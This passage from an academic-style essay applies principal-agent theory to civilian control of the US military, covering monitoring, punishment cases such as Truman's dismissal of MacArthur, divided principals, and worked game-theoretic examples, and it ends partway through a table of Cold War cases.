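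Third, military performance can suffer when amateurs intervene. Sulmasy and Yoo warn that detailed civilian direction gives up much of the benefit of delegating to specialists and could harm the mission. This harm is real but hard to measure, because civilians do not intervene at random. Posen found that they often intervene in doctrine after a military failure. A comparison of wars with and without civilian intervention might therefore show more failure where civilians intervened, even if they had helped. A politician who questions generals closely may also catch mistakes the generals would have missed.

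Finally, officers value autonomy, so they resent close monitoring even when they have nothing to hide. Civilians can therefore use it as a penalty too. Resentful officers may also come to care less about what civilians want, which widens the preference gap that made monitoring necessary.

### When monitoring gets cheaper

In Feaver's model, as Owens summarizes it, the higher the cost of monitoring, the less intrusive it is likely to be. Monitoring should therefore become more intrusive as its cost falls. If a president has to wait weeks for a letter from the front, asking about a particular attack is nearly pointless. If he can watch the attack on a screen, asking another question takes almost no effort, and he will probably ask it even when he has only a slight suspicion that something is wrong.

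Technology has made it much easier for civilians to watch military operations, but has reduced the overall burden of monitoring far less. Sulmasy and Yoo write that officials at the Pentagon and the White House now receive an unprecedented amount of information on operations as they happen, and can issue instructions that leave little discretion. But officials still need judgment to interpret a live picture of a battle, and having one probably makes amateur intervention more tempting.

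Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, asked how officers respond to this change. They expected that as presidents became better able to monitor operations and officers saw their autonomy disappearing, the two sides would bargain more over how many resources the president commits to a crisis. They would bargain tacitly, through hints and conduct more than open offers. A commander who knows that Washington will watch every flight has little chance to expand a limited mission once it is under way. He has a better chance before it starts, when he can make it plain that he would be comfortable only with a larger force.

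To test the idea, Coletta and Feaver compared case studies of limited American uses of force from different technological eras, and found support for it. The comparison suits the question because the United States kept the same basic system of civilian control while its communications improved. But it cannot isolate the effect of technology, since operations from different eras also differ in their enemies, their presidents and how much the public cared about them, any of which could affect how hard officers bargain over resources. The result suggests that the pattern occurs but does not establish how large it is.

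If this is right, better surveillance moves some of the conflict from the operation itself to the advice generals give beforehand. That would be awkward for civilians, because advice is the part of a general's work that cameras reveal least about.

### When watching reduces effort

Economists usually expect monitoring to increase effort. Rauh and Seccia (2005), in *Incentives, Monitoring, and Motivation*, describe two standard versions of the argument. In one, which is closer to Feaver's, monitoring raises the chance of catching a shirker. In the other, an agent's output is effort plus luck, and pay is a fixed sum plus a share of output. Monitoring measures performance more accurately, so luck affects pay less. Because agents dislike risky pay, the principal can then offer them a larger share of output, and they work harder.

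However, Rauh and Seccia cite a 1995 study by Harry Barkema suggesting that monitoring can be counterproductive when the principal and agent have a close relationship. The usual explanation is that monitoring signals distrust, which makes people lose some of their own motivation to do the job well. By this reasoning, a president who personally checks up on a general he sees every week might do more harm than an auditor who inspects every command on the same schedule.

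Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested a similar effect in an experiment published in 2006 as *The Hidden Costs of Control*. They paired participants as principals and agents and gave each agent 120 points. Agents could give up any number of points, and the principal received two for each one. Before the agent chose, the principal could either require a minimum contribution or leave the agent free. When the minimum was 10 points, agents gave an average of 17.5 if the principal imposed it and 23 if the principal left them free. Purely selfish agents would have given nothing if left free, so a principal who expected selfishness should always have required the minimum. Most of the agents who reacted badly to the requirement said they saw it as a sign of distrust and a restriction on their choice.

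A required minimum is closer to a limit on delegation than to an inspection, so the experiment is more direct evidence about detailed orders than about audits. The participants also played for small stakes and had no career or chain of command to consider. The loss depended on how strict the minimum was, because compulsion can make up for the lost goodwill if the minimum is high enough.

Rauh and Seccia propose an explanation that doesn't involve distrust. In their model, uncertainty about pay makes agents anxious, and working harder reduces the anxiety. Closer monitoring removes some of the uncertainty, so agents who were too worried to concentrate may do better, but those who were working hard to stop worrying may ease off. A principal might therefore choose to monitor incompletely even if monitoring were free. This result is theoretical, and there is also strong evidence that ordinary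 incentives work. Rauh and Seccia cite Edward Lazear's finding that productivity rose by about 44 percent when the Safelite Glass Corporation switched from hourly wages to paying workers by the piece.

Much of what civilians need from senior officers, however, is harder to count than windshields. Civilians can require a general to file a report every Friday and will know if he misses one, but they cannot as easily require him to volunteer bad news or look for a cheaper plan than the one he prefers. If close monitoring does reduce voluntary effort among officers, civilians would find these kinds of effort the hardest to replace with orders.

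## When civilians punish and when they do not

Civilians can learn through monitoring that an officer has shirked, but he has little reason to stop unless he expects to be punished. Feaver treats punishment as uncertain, so officers act on their own estimate of it. In Sulmasy and Yoo's account of his model, the expected punishment for shirking is the probability that civilians discover it, multiplied by the probability that they then punish it and by the severity of the penalty. If a president never punishes shirking, the product is zero, so even perfect monitoring does not deter it.

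Officers have to estimate the probability of punishment from little evidence, such as how the president treated the last general who crossed him and whether they would have allies in Congress. A single dismissal, or a single failure to dismiss, can therefore change the behavior of many officers whom nobody has threatened.

### Five kinds of punishment

*Agency Theory* reproduces Feaver's list of the penalties civilians can use. The mildest is often closer monitoring, which spares the president a public accusation.

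Civilians can also cut a service's budget or withdraw its privileges. Feaver thinks a budget cut suits a service that has exaggerated a threat to get more money, since it denies the service that money. But the cut affects everyone in the service, including those who gave honest estimates, and if the threat turns out to be real, the whole country is less protected.

Forced departure is a more precise punishment. The US military already discharges officers who fail to win promotion within a set time, and civilians can make a disgraced officer retire at a lower rank, with a smaller pension. Janis Karpinski, the brigadier general in charge of Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, left the service as a colonel. But according to The Nation's *The Case for Demilitarizing the Military*, the Pentagon let General David Petraeus keep his rank and full four-star retirement pay after a court gave him probation and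 a $100,000 fine for illegally passing on highly classified material. We would expect this contrast if fame protects officers, but the two offenses were too different for the comparison to prove it.

Military courts can imprison officers, but Outside the Beltway's *Unequal Military Justice is Good Policy* describes courts-martial of generals and admirals as exceedingly rare, and cites a lawmaker's complaint that the Air Force had never tried a general. The first conviction of an Air Force general came in 2022, when a court-martial found Major General William Cooley guilty of abusive sexual contact, an offense unrelated to policy. Courts are a poor remedy for most of the shirking that concerns Feaver, because a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a general deliberately padded an estimate or carried out an order slowly.

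Feaver's last category, extralegal action, ranges from a private scolding to Stalin's purge of the Soviet officer corps in the 1930s, in which the regime shot thousands of officers for suspected disloyalty. Between these extremes, a president can publicly reprimand an adviser or stop seeing him. Losing access is a serious penalty for a general whose influence depends on the president's attention, and the president can impose it without a hearing or paperwork. Feaver also considered defeat in war as a possible punishment for bad civil-military arrangements, but concluded that wars are too rare for this to matter much.

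### What punishment costs the punisher

Civilians don't always punish an officer they catch shirking, presumably because punishment can hurt them too. The most visible risk is in punishing a popular officer. When a president fires a famous general, voters may ask which of the two knows more about war, and many will decide it is the general.

Punishing an officer also does more political damage to some presidents than to others. A president with a strong record on defense can dismiss a general and expect the public to assume he had a reason. A president whom the military already distrusts will look vindictive or incompetent if he does the same. Officers can see this too, so they are likely to shirk more under a weak president, who has more to lose by punishing them.

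Dismissal also loses expertise that may be hard to replace. Stalin's purge killed three of the five Soviet marshals, and historians often blame it in part for the Red Army's poor performance against Finland in the winter of 1939–40. The officers who remain may also conclude that bad news is dangerous to deliver. (OpenAI's board met a civilian version of the problem in 2023, when most of the company's staff threatened to follow the chief executive it had dismissed.)

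Finally, an officer may have allies in Congress, who can hold hearings about the dismissal, refuse to confirm a successor, or write the officer's preferred policy into law.

These drawbacks explain why a president might hesitate to punish an officer, but not which presidents do so anyway. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, studied this question through two cases where they saw little doubt that insubordination had occurred. President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur during the Korean War, while President Clinton kept General Colin Powell in his post after Powell helped defeat Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. Because both generals made their opposition public, the cases help separate the decision to punish from the problem of detecting insubordination.

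### Truman and MacArthur

MacArthur took command of the United Nations forces in Korea in July 1950. That September he landed troops at Inchon, far behind the North Korean lines, despite the Joint Chiefs' doubts, and the landing's success added to the fame he had won in the Pacific. He then advanced toward the Chinese border. China intervened in strength in November and drove his forces back. Truman settled on a limited war and a negotiated end, but MacArthur wanted to blockade China and bomb targets there.

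In December Truman ordered officials and commanders to clear public statements on foreign policy with Washington. In March 1951 MacArthur learned that Truman was about to propose talks and issued his own statement, which belittled China's military power and hinted that the war might spread there. Truman shelved the proposal. MacArthur had also written to Joseph Martin, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, supporting Martin's call to use Chinese Nationalist troops against the Communists. Martin read the letter aloud in the House on April 5.

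Truman consulted George Marshall, the secretary of defense, and General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The chiefs agreed that, on military grounds alone, MacArthur should be removed. On April 11 Truman announced the dismissal and gave the command to General Matthew Ridgway. Ridgway had already steadied the front as commander of the largest American force in Korea, so Truman lost less expertise than he might have.

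The dismissal hurt Truman badly in other ways. According to War on the Rocks, it caused a political uproar that seriously damaged his popularity, and protesters burned him in effigy. A speaker on WNYC Studios' *The Military Stands Up To Trump* thought MacArthur had probably been the more popular man even before this. MacArthur came home to cheering crowds and addressed a joint session of Congress. But the chiefs' support, which had helped Truman before the dismissal, helped him again that spring. Marshall, Bradley and the other chiefs defended the president's strategy in Senate hearings, and enthusiasm for MacArthur's faded.

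In Feaver's account, as Owens summarizes it, Truman's firing of MacArthur raised officers' expectation of punishment throughout the Cold War. Part of the reason is that an unpopular president had fired a national hero despite the political damage to himself, so few generals could assume that their own fame would save them. A speaker on WNYC Studios thinks officers still remember the lesson as "don't pull a MacArthur."

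### Clinton and Powell

Clinton promised during the 1992 campaign to end the ban on openly gay service members. Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, opposed the change. He had become a celebrity during the Gulf War, while Clinton faced questions about whether he had dodged the draft for Vietnam. The political scientist Suzanne Nielsen notes that some observers blamed the trouble between them on the combination of a president who lacked credibility on military affairs and a popular, activist chairman. Others pointed to the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which had given the chairman new authority. Scholars never agreed on how serious the trouble was.

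Clinton's plan met a campaign of lobbying and leaks, and in January 1993 he postponed the decision for six months. In July he announced "Don't Ask, Don't Tell," which let gay people serve if they hid their orientation. Congress put the restriction into law that autumn. Powell stayed until his term ended in September, and Clinton awarded him the Presidential Medal of Freedom on the day he retired.

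Sulmasy and Yoo write that Clinton could not remove or otherwise punish a general as well known as Powell. Clinton had the legal power to remove him, since the chairman serves at the president's pleasure, so they must mean that doing so would have hurt Clinton too much politically. This is plausible, but it assumes that Clinton thought Powell had done something that deserved punishment.

Bessner and Lorber treat the insubordination as clear, but it is clearer for MacArthur, who defied a written directive, than for Powell. Until January 20, 1993, Powell's commander in chief was George H. W. Bush, whose administration supported the ban, so Powell could oppose Clinton's plan without opposing his own principal. Afterward he owed Clinton candid advice and owed Congress honest answers to its questions. The leaks and the lobbying are harder to defend, but Sulmasy and Yoo attribute them to the military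 in general, not to Powell personally. If Clinton thought Powell had mostly stayed within his role, we can infer little from his decision to keep Powell about how damaging it would have been to remove him.

### Two conditions for punishment

Bessner and Lorber derive two conditions from these cases. The first is salience, or how much the issue matters, and the second is whether the civilian has the military's support for punishing the officer.

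The conditions fit the cases of MacArthur and Powell well. Truman believed that MacArthur's strategy risked a wider war with China and perhaps the Soviet Union, and few issues could matter more to a president. Clinton had campaigned mainly on the economy and had reason to save his political strength for it. The chiefs also supported Truman, but under Clinton they agreed with Powell. Any successor from the senior ranks would probably have held the same view, so dismissing Powell would not have narrowed the preference gap.

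The general's popularity is not one of the two conditions because it can't explain the different outcomes by itself. Truman fired MacArthur, who was a national hero too. Popularity may matter less when other generals side with the president. A famous general has an advantage because the public thinks he knows more about war than a politician does, but other generals can credibly say that he is wrong.

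The second condition is a problem for civilian supremacy, because if a president needs officers' support to punish an officer, a united officer corps holds something close to a veto. A general who first makes sure that his colleagues agree with him risks much less by defying the president than one who acts alone. Civilians therefore have the least power to punish when the military as a whole disagrees with them, which is also when they are likely to face the most shirking.

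These two cases can't test the conditions, because Bessner and Lorber worked the conditions out from them. Truman met both conditions and Clinton met neither, so we can't tell whether a president needs both or only one. The cases also differ in other ways, since MacArthur commanded an army in wartime and his statements could wreck a negotiation within hours, whereas Powell was an adviser in a dispute over personnel policy. A better test would use cases where the president cared intensely about an issue but had no military support, or had the support but cared little. The dismissals of 2010 and of 2025 and 2026 add some variety.

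The two cases also differed in Congress's role, which neither condition captures. Members of Congress could applaud MacArthur and hold hearings, but they could not give him back his command. Congress could legislate on gay service members, though, and Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, opposed the president of his own party on the issue. Clinton might have failed to change the policy even if he had fired Powell.

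### One agent with two principals

In *Political Institutions and Military Change* (1994), the political scientist Deborah Avant compared the US Army in Vietnam with the British Army in the Boer War and the Malayan Emergency. She assumed that military leaders respond to civilian goals when they expect rewards for doing so, and argued that a country's political institutions shape those expectations. In Britain, the executive depends on a majority in parliament, so the two seldom give the army conflicting instructions. Her theory centers on the American system, in which voters elect the president and Congress separately and both have authority over the military.

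Avant explained how divided civilian control affects punishment in an essay for a collection edited by Davis (1996), *Civil-Military Relations and the Not-Quite Wars of the Present and Future*. When one branch controls the military, officers have no other branch to appeal to. Civilians can punish them afterward at little electoral risk, and officers who know this tend to anticipate what the civilians want. When two branches share control, an officer threatened by one can turn to the other for protection. Officers also gain influence over policy, because each side in a civilian dispute wants to quote a general who agrees with it.

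Her example is the period after the Civil War, when army leaders sided with Congress because both wanted a more active Reconstruction policy in the South than President Andrew Johnson did. In 1867 Congress limited Johnson's power to punish by requiring him to send all orders to the army through General Ulysses Grant and barring him from removing Grant without the Senate's approval. Johnson could still replace lower-ranking generals, and did, but when he tried to remove his secretary of war, who had also sided with Congress, the House impeached him. Erickson (2022), in *Inescapable*, examines the same years and describes both political polarization and the army's prestige as very high. He argues that civilians and officers are least likely to respect civilian control under this combination, because polarization gives them a motive to break the rules and prestige gives them the opportunity.

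Congress and the president can also weaken each other's control of the military when they agree on the goal. According to Avant, many members of Congress accepted President Kennedy's strategy of "flexible response," which called for military options besides nuclear retaliation, but disliked how his secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, supervised the services. This disagreement over supervision left the Army freer to interpret Kennedy's call to prepare for counterinsurgency, the fight against guerrillas.

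Avant thinks that some officers, instead of exploiting such divisions, become cautious because they cannot satisfy everybody. In the 1990s, she writes, civilians wanted plans for intervening in dangerous places without casualties and on a shrinking budget. No plan could reliably meet all these demands, and failing on any of them would anger someone in Congress or the administration. Officers therefore had good reason to propose small, well-documented steps that would protect them from blame. A president could easily mistake this caution for deliberate delay.

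Sulmasy and Yoo cite military historians who suggest that open opposition by Powell and the military delayed American intervention in the Balkans by four years. Avant argues that the first decisions not to use force there had more to do with allies and domestic politics than with military opposition, and that civilians eventually intervened in both Bosnia and Haiti despite the military's reservations. She also observes that military advice on these crises tended to become public only when Congress had openly disagreed with the president. The two accounts are hard to separate, because the generals' public stance against intervention could have strengthened the domestic opposition that Avant treats as a separate cause.

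Michael Desch similarly argues in *Civilian Control of the Military* (1999) that few issues clearly set civilians on one side and officers on the other, and that what looks like a civil-military conflict may be a fight among civilians in which officers have joined one side. If so, punishing the officers would not settle the civilians' disagreement. Avant recommends that civilians agree among themselves first. She sees some benefit in military hesitation until they do, since the framers of the Constitution wanted to make mistaken policies harder to carry out, and the United States had suffered greatly in Vietnam from a commitment it could not sustain.

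Feaver would probably reply that checking the president is Congress's job, and that a general's shirking is still shirking even when it helps Congress do that job. Avant's theory can also overstate how much officers gain from a divided government. Harnly, for example, found that divided principals did not reliably give the Air Force more autonomy.

### Does punishment need the soldier's consent?

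MacArthur never accepted the principle behind his dismissal. In a speech to the Massachusetts legislature in July 1951, he warned against what he called the new and dangerous idea that soldiers owe their primary loyalty to "those who temporarily exercise the authority of the Executive Branch." But he had already handed over his command and flown home, and no unit had refused to serve under Ridgway.

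Feaver limits his theory to countries where soldiers comply in this way. Elsewhere, an attempt to discipline a general may provoke the coup it was meant to prevent, and he notes that this has happened many times.

*Agency Theory* rejects this limit and argues that the strategic contest between civilians and soldiers continues as long as a real civilian government exists, whatever the soldiers believe about its rights. A government too weak to punish its army may also get help from abroad. Regional organizations can impose sanctions or send troops after a coup. For lesser offenses, the article suggests that they could exclude an army from prestigious joint forces, withdraw training, or expel its officers from foreign military colleges.

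The article's main example of successful punishment is Lesotho in 1998. After a disputed election, protests spread and junior soldiers mutinied against their commanders. South Africa and Botswana sent troops under the authority of the Southern African Development Community, a regional bloc, to stop a suspected coup. They restored the government's control, but only after dozens of people had died in the fighting and looters had burned much of the capital's center. Outsiders can evidently punish an army without its consent, but the South African soldiers were obeying their own civilian government, so this remedy still requires an army somewhere that accepts civilian control.

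The other example is weaker. The African Union suspended Mauritania after a coup in 2005, but the article concedes that the suspension did not reverse the coup. The officers held elections in 2007, as they had promised, though it is hard to say how much the suspension contributed. In August 2008 the new president dismissed several senior generals, and they overthrew him the same day. This second coup, which came after the article was published, is almost exactly what one would expect from Feaver's restriction.

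Lesotho's later history supports the article better than the article's own examples do. In August 2014 the prime minister dismissed the army's commander, Tlali Kamoli, who refused to go. Soldiers seized police stations, and the prime minister fled to South Africa. That October the regional bloc brokered an agreement that sent Kamoli abroad on leave, but a new government reinstated him in May 2015. A regional inquiry then recommended his removal, and under continuing pressure he retired in December 2016. Regional pressure apparently helped bring about a punishment that the prime minister who dismissed him could not impose alone, although this took more than two years and a change of government nearly prevented it.

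So the article is right that consent can be partial. Where soldiers do not accept punishment but neighbors might impose it, Feaver's calculation can still work by giving punishment a low probability. The calculation would also have to include the soldiers' option of seizing power when threatened, which may be partly why Feaver thought the theory would need significant modification for countries prone to coups.

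All of these cases involve mutinies, coups or open defiance, but Feaver built the theory to explain how civilians get the policies they want from day to day. Neighboring governments easily notice a coup, but they are unlikely to notice a padded estimate or a slow response to an order. The African Peer Review Mechanism, through which governments assess one another, might in principle examine such conduct, but according to the article it is voluntary and carries relatively little weight. The milder penalties listed in the article would suit everyday shirking better than an invasion would, but the article gives no case in which a regional body used one for that purpose.

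## The model worked through with numbers

Feaver presents his theory as a formal game in the fourth chapter of *Armed Servants*. In this game, the effect of the chance of punishment depends on several other quantities.

In the simplest form of the game, civilians delegate a task and decide whether to monitor it intrusively. The military sees their decision, then works or shirks. If it shirks, civilians may notice, and if they notice, they may punish it. Civilians therefore have to reason backward, working out what the military would do with and without intrusive monitoring, then choosing the option that leaves them better off.

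Soldiers compare the punishment they expect, which Sulmasy and Yoo described as a product of three factors, with what they would gain by shirking. Let g be that gain, d the detection probability, q the punishment probability, and c the cost of the punishment to the military. The military works when

d × q × c > g

The gain g usually grows with the preference gap. If soldiers want almost exactly what civilians want, g is close to zero and even a small chance of punishment is enough to deter shirking.

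Whether civilians should monitor intrusively depends on how soldiers would respond. If soldiers would work anyway, intrusive monitoring is a waste. If they would work only under intrusive monitoring, civilians should use it whenever it costs less than the damage from the shirking it prevents. If they would shirk regardless, it is worth using only if it costs less than the extra damage civilians can undo by catching more of the shirking.

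### One mission, four outcomes

In an invented example, a president orders the army to train a small ally's border guards. The army would rather keep its best instructors at home to prepare for a large war, so it considers sending a few weak ones, late. If it did, the president would lose 30 points. If he finds out, he can send marines instead and recover 25 of the 30, but the army still keeps its instructors.

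The president would lose 10 points by using inspectors and weekly reports, which would raise the detection probability from 0.2 to 0.7. The probability without them is above zero because the ally or a reporter may complain. The army would lose 40 points if punished, perhaps with a budget cut and a blocked promotion. The army's points and the president's need not measure the same thing, since each side compares only its own.

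Suppose the army would gain 10 by shirking and thinks it has a 0.6 chance of being punished if caught. Without inspectors, it expects a punishment of 0.2 × 0.6 × 40 = 4.8, which is less than 10, so it shirks. With inspectors, it expects 0.7 × 0.6 × 40 = 16.8, so it works. If the president does not monitor, he loses 30 but has a 0.2 chance of recovering 25, for an average loss of 25. If he monitors, he loses only the 10 he spends on inspectors, so he monitors and the army works.

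Changing one figure at a time produces the other three outcomes.

| Figures | Army's expected punishment, unmonitored | Army's expected punishment, monitored | President's loss, not monitoring | President's loss, monitoring | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 10, q = 0.6, monitoring costs 10 | 0.2 × 0.6 × 40 = 4.8 | 0.7 × 0.6 × 40 = 16.8 | 30 − 0.2 × 25 = 25 | 10 | Monitors; army works |
| q falls to 0.3 | 0.2 × 0.3 × 40 = 2.4 | 0.7 × 0.3 × 40 = 8.4 | 30 − 0.2 × 25 = 25 | 10 + 30 − 0.7 × 25 = 22.5 | Monitors; army shirks |
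| g falls to 4 | 0.2 × 0.6 × 40 = 4.8 | 0.7 × 0.6 × 40 = 16.8 | 0 | 10 | Does not monitor; army works |
| Monitoring costs 35 | 0.2 × 0.6 × 40 = 4.8 | 0.7 × 0.6 × 40 = 16.8 | 30 − 0.2 × 25 = 25 | 35 | Does not monitor; army shirks |

Monitoring an agent who will shirk anyway, the combination Feaver saw in the Clinton years, is worthwhile only if detection is useful in itself. In the example, detection is useful because the president can send the marines instead. Inspectors raise the chance of catching the army by 0.5, and catching it is worth 25 points, so they add 12.5 points, more than the 10 he gives up to use them. If the marines could recover only 15 points, inspectors would add 7.5 and he would do better without them. A president who had nobody else to send and was not going to punish the army would gain only a record of the shirking he failed to prevent.

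This outcome also depends on the army keeping its gain after the president catches it. If the army lost just 2.5 of its 10 points when caught, shirking under inspection would be worth 10 − 0.7 × 2.5 = 8.25 on average, slightly less than the expected punishment of 8.4, and the army would work. The outcome therefore fits foot-dragging on an unwelcome mission, because a service that is caught still escapes the job when another takes over. It fits a padded budget request less well, because civilians who spot the padding can refuse the money. With a low enough chance of punishment, though, a service might pad the request anyway. At q = 0.1, the army would shirk even if detection wiped out its whole gain, since it would expect to gain 0.3 × 10 = 3 against an expected punishment of 0.7 × 0.1 × 40 = 2.8.

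When g falls to 4, the result resembles Huntington's bargain, in which soldiers obey and civilians leave them alone. But the army still obeys only because the expected punishment, 4.8, is slightly greater than g. If the army came to think that the president would punish four times in ten instead of six, the expected punishment would fall to 3.2 and the army would start to shirk. An observer who saw only that the army obeyed could not tell whether it wished to shirk.

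The president who faces a monitoring cost of 35 tolerates shirking because monitoring would leave him worse off than the shirking does. He needs a way to detect shirking at a lower monitoring cost, since tougher punishment would not help him much. Even if he were certain to punish every offense he noticed, an unmonitored army would face an expected punishment of 0.2 × 1 × 40 = 8, which is still less than the 10 it gains by shirking.

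Wood (2026), in *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense*, suggests one. He draws on Gordon Tullock, an economist of bureaucracy, who observed that agents are easier to judge when several of them do the same job. American law instead gives each service its own missions, and the services have divided the work further by agreement. Wood thinks more overlap would give civilians something to compare. In the Second World War, for instance, President Roosevelt noticed how little staff work lay behind his own chiefs' plans only when he saw the studies that supported British ones. If marines were already training border guards in the country next door, the army's weak instructors would stand out. Even without inspectors, a detection probability of 0.45 would be enough to make the army work (0.45 × 0.6 × 40 = 10.8).

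One of Wood's own cases suggests a drawback to competition, which is that the advice it produces may be more welcome without being more accurate. When the Joint Chiefs recommended sending another 90,000 troops to Vietnam, the commandant of the Marine Corps dissented and offered a plan that needed only 5,000 more marines. President Johnson, who wanted a small commitment for electoral reasons, chose the commandant's plan.

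### Blame for bad luck

The example assumes that civilians never mistake working for shirking, but in a large organization they easily could. Wood repeats Tullock's calculation for a ten-level hierarchy in which subordinates at each level carry out 90 percent of what their superiors want. At the bottom, only about 35 percent of what the leader wants gets done (0.9 to the tenth power). The calculation is crude, since real superiors notice and correct some failures. Still, the Army's chief of staff oversees more than 450,000 active-duty personnel, and a president who sees a botched operation may not know whether the chief resisted the order or parts of it were lost as it passed down the ranks.

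Mistaken blame weakens deterrence because an army that works may be punished anyway. Suppose inspectors catch a shirking army 70 percent of the time but also blame a working one 30 percent of the time. Shirking then raises the army's chance of being blamed by 0.4 and its expected punishment by 0.4 × 0.6 × 40 = 9.6. That is less than the 10 it gains from shirking, so the army shirks under the same monitoring that kept it working before. Inspectors who can tell a lazy commander from an unlucky one may be worth more to this president than additional inspectors.

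Divided principals can have a similar effect. As Harnly notes, Feaver knew that the military answers to several principals but built the model around one. If Congress restored half of what the president took away, the army would lose 20 instead of 40 when punished. It would expect to lose 8.4 under inspection and would again shirk.

### When soldiers cannot see who is watching

In the model so far, the army has known whether inspectors were coming. In practice, officers often know that a report is due but not whether anyone will read it. Wood describes hundreds of war games a year, each of which can produce a report hundreds of pages long, and senior officials often leave these reports unread. In that situation the two sides in effect choose at the same time, which theorists call an inspection game.

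With the starting figures (g = 10, q = 0.6, monitoring costs 10), neither side can now settle on one course. If the army always worked, the president would stop monitoring. The army would then shirk, the president would start monitoring again, and the army would go back to working. The only stable result is for both to act unpredictably. The president monitors about 43 percent of the time, which leaves the army indifferent between working and shirking. The army shirks 80 percent of the time, so the president's expected gain from monitoring equals its cost (0.8 × 12.5 = 10).

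If the punishment rises from 40 points to 60, the army still shirks 80 percent of the time. Monitoring falls to about 16 percent, because a heavier penalty lets the president keep the army indifferent with fewer inspections. The rate of shirking depends on the president's gains and losses, which the penalty does not change. Shirking would fall to 40 percent if monitoring took 5 points from the president instead of 10.

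The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument about crime. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker had argued that crime depends on the probability of detection and the size of the penalty, so that, as Spengler summarizes it, a government gets the best deterrence from the heaviest penalties and the least detection effort. Becker treated the chance of detection as something criminals take as given. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, treated the police as players who adjust to what criminals do. In *Penalty and Crime* (1993) he reported the same result from two further models, one in which both sides have incomplete information and one in which they have more strategies. In both, heavier penalties changed the behavior of the police but not the level of crime.

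Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen objected in 1992 that the result depends on both sides moving at once. Their objection holds in the example, where a heavier penalty can deter the army if it sees the inspectors before it chooses. With q at 0.3, the monitored army shirked because it expected a punishment of only 8.4. If the penalty rose to 50 points, it would expect a punishment of 10.5 and work.

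When the army cannot see the monitoring, penalties stop mattering only in the range where civilians need monitoring to deter shirking. Once the penalty passes about 83 points (with q at 0.6), the 0.2 chance that somebody will complain is enough to make the army work whether or not anyone is inspecting.

Other revisions of the game differ on how the severity of punishment affects offending. *Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilt Tsebelis's version using findings mainly from British criminal justice, and concluded that severity may have an effect after all, though a less reliable one than programs that reward people for obeying the law. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* found that a more severe expected punishment can reduce deterrence, because the authorities can then sustain less monitoring.

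Whether heavier penalties deter an army seems to depend on how visible the oversight is. Officers will almost certainly notice detailed orders, resident inspectors or a public hearing, so heavier penalties should make these deter more. They are less likely to help where officers have to guess whether anybody reads the file. Civilians also have good reason to make their monitoring visible, because hidden monitoring catches some shirking but prevents less of it. With the starting figures, the president loses 10 points when the army can see the inspectors in advance and 20 on average when it cannot.

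### When punishment is costly

In all these versions, the punishment probability, q, is fixed, but it depends partly on what the president himself would lose by punishing the army. Suppose he would lose 8 points. By the time he catches the army shirking, the marines are on their way, and punishment would recover nothing more. If he cared only about this mission, he would let the offense go. An army that understood this would set q to zero and shirk, however severe the official penalty.

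The president's reason to punish is the effect on later missions. If leniency would convince the army that he never punishes, he would lose 22.5 points on each future mission of this sort instead of 10. Punishing loses him 8 points, so it is worthwhile even for the sake of one more mission, provided he is fairly sure that the mission will come and that the army will then expect him to punish again. A president about to leave office has less reason to punish, since most of the benefit would go to his successor. Officers know when his term ends, so the model would lead us to expect more shirking late in a presidency.

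Theorists usually treat this problem as a repeated game. Powell (2019), in *Why Some Persistent Problems Persist*, describes the approach as common in research on counterinsurgency, client states and proxy wars, where neither side can bind itself to an agreement and breaking one leads to punishment later. Padró i Miquel and Yared developed one of the most complete versions in *The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (2012).

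In their model, a government relies on a local authority to prevent disturbances such as riots, terrorism or tax evasion. In each period the government either leaves the job to the local authority or steps in and does it itself, with as much force as it chooses. When it delegates, it sees the size of the disturbance but not how hard the authority tried, and a large disturbance may result from negligence or bad luck. Greater force hurts both sides, and neither can commit itself in advance.

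If the two sides played this game only once, the authority would have no reason to make an effort, and the government would take over with the minimum of force. When the game is repeated, the two sides can do better by alternating between periods of cooperation, in which the authority tries hard, and periods of punishment, which begin after a large enough disturbance. Since the authority tries hard during cooperation, the disturbance that sets off a punishment is bad luck, and the government can work this out. It has to punish anyway, because otherwise the authority would stop trying in later periods of cooperation.

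Padró i Miquel and Yared show that these punishments also have to end if the government cannot commit itself, because it will use force only if it expects cooperation afterward. The more force it uses, the sooner cooperation has to resume, so beyond a certain point more force shortens the punishment so much that it becomes less harsh overall. A government able to commit itself would make the punishments last forever, because that would give the authority the strongest incentive beforehand.

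Padró i Miquel and Yared illustrate the model with the early Roman Empire, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and the Chechen wars, in which governments punished with troops. They do not extend it to a president disciplining the Pentagon, who uses much milder methods. The closest equivalent to using troops is probably a spell of intrusive monitoring, which also burdens both sides and replaces the agent's judgment with the principal's. If the logic carries over, even a military that mostly works would face a crackdown from time to time, usually after a conspicuous failure, and later regain its autonomy.

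The model also predicts that these crackdowns would become more frequent and more severe, but shorter, if the work became more burdensome for the agent, as it might for an army given missions it dislikes. Feaver's simpler game has no such cycle, because in the starting example the monitored army always works and the president never has to punish it. In the repeated game he does have to punish it, so a crackdown would not by itself be evidence that the officers had shirked.

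## Tests on the US military from 1945 to 2000

Feaver's game allows several combinations of monitoring and obedience, so testing the theory requires evidence about which ones occurred and why. He examines that evidence in three chapters of *Armed Servants*. Chapter 5 covers the Cold War, chapter 6 covers the quarrels of the 1990s, and chapter 7 gives a more detailed account of decisions about using force after the Cold War.

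### Twenty-nine Cold War decisions

Feaver built his list of cases from two earlier lists. The political scientist Richard Betts had collected cases in which senior policymakers considered sending American forces into combat, whether or not they did so. Desch had collected disputes between civilians and officers. Feaver recorded whether civilians and the military agreed in each case, what they disagreed about, and whether the military then worked or shirked. His full list also includes disputes over budgets, personnel and equipment.

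Tier (2021), a doctoral dissertation at Duke, reused the cases about force. Twenty-nine of them fall in the Cold War, from the Berlin airlift of 1948 to the invasion of Panama in 1989. The military worked in 23 cases and shirked in six. But in 11 of the 29, civilians and officers agreed, so officers had no reason to shirk. The 18 cases where they disagreed are a better test, and their results differ by date.

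| Cold War decisions about force | Military worked | Military shirked |
|---|---|---|
| The two sides agreed | 11 | 0 |
| They disagreed, 1948–1968 | 10 | 2 |
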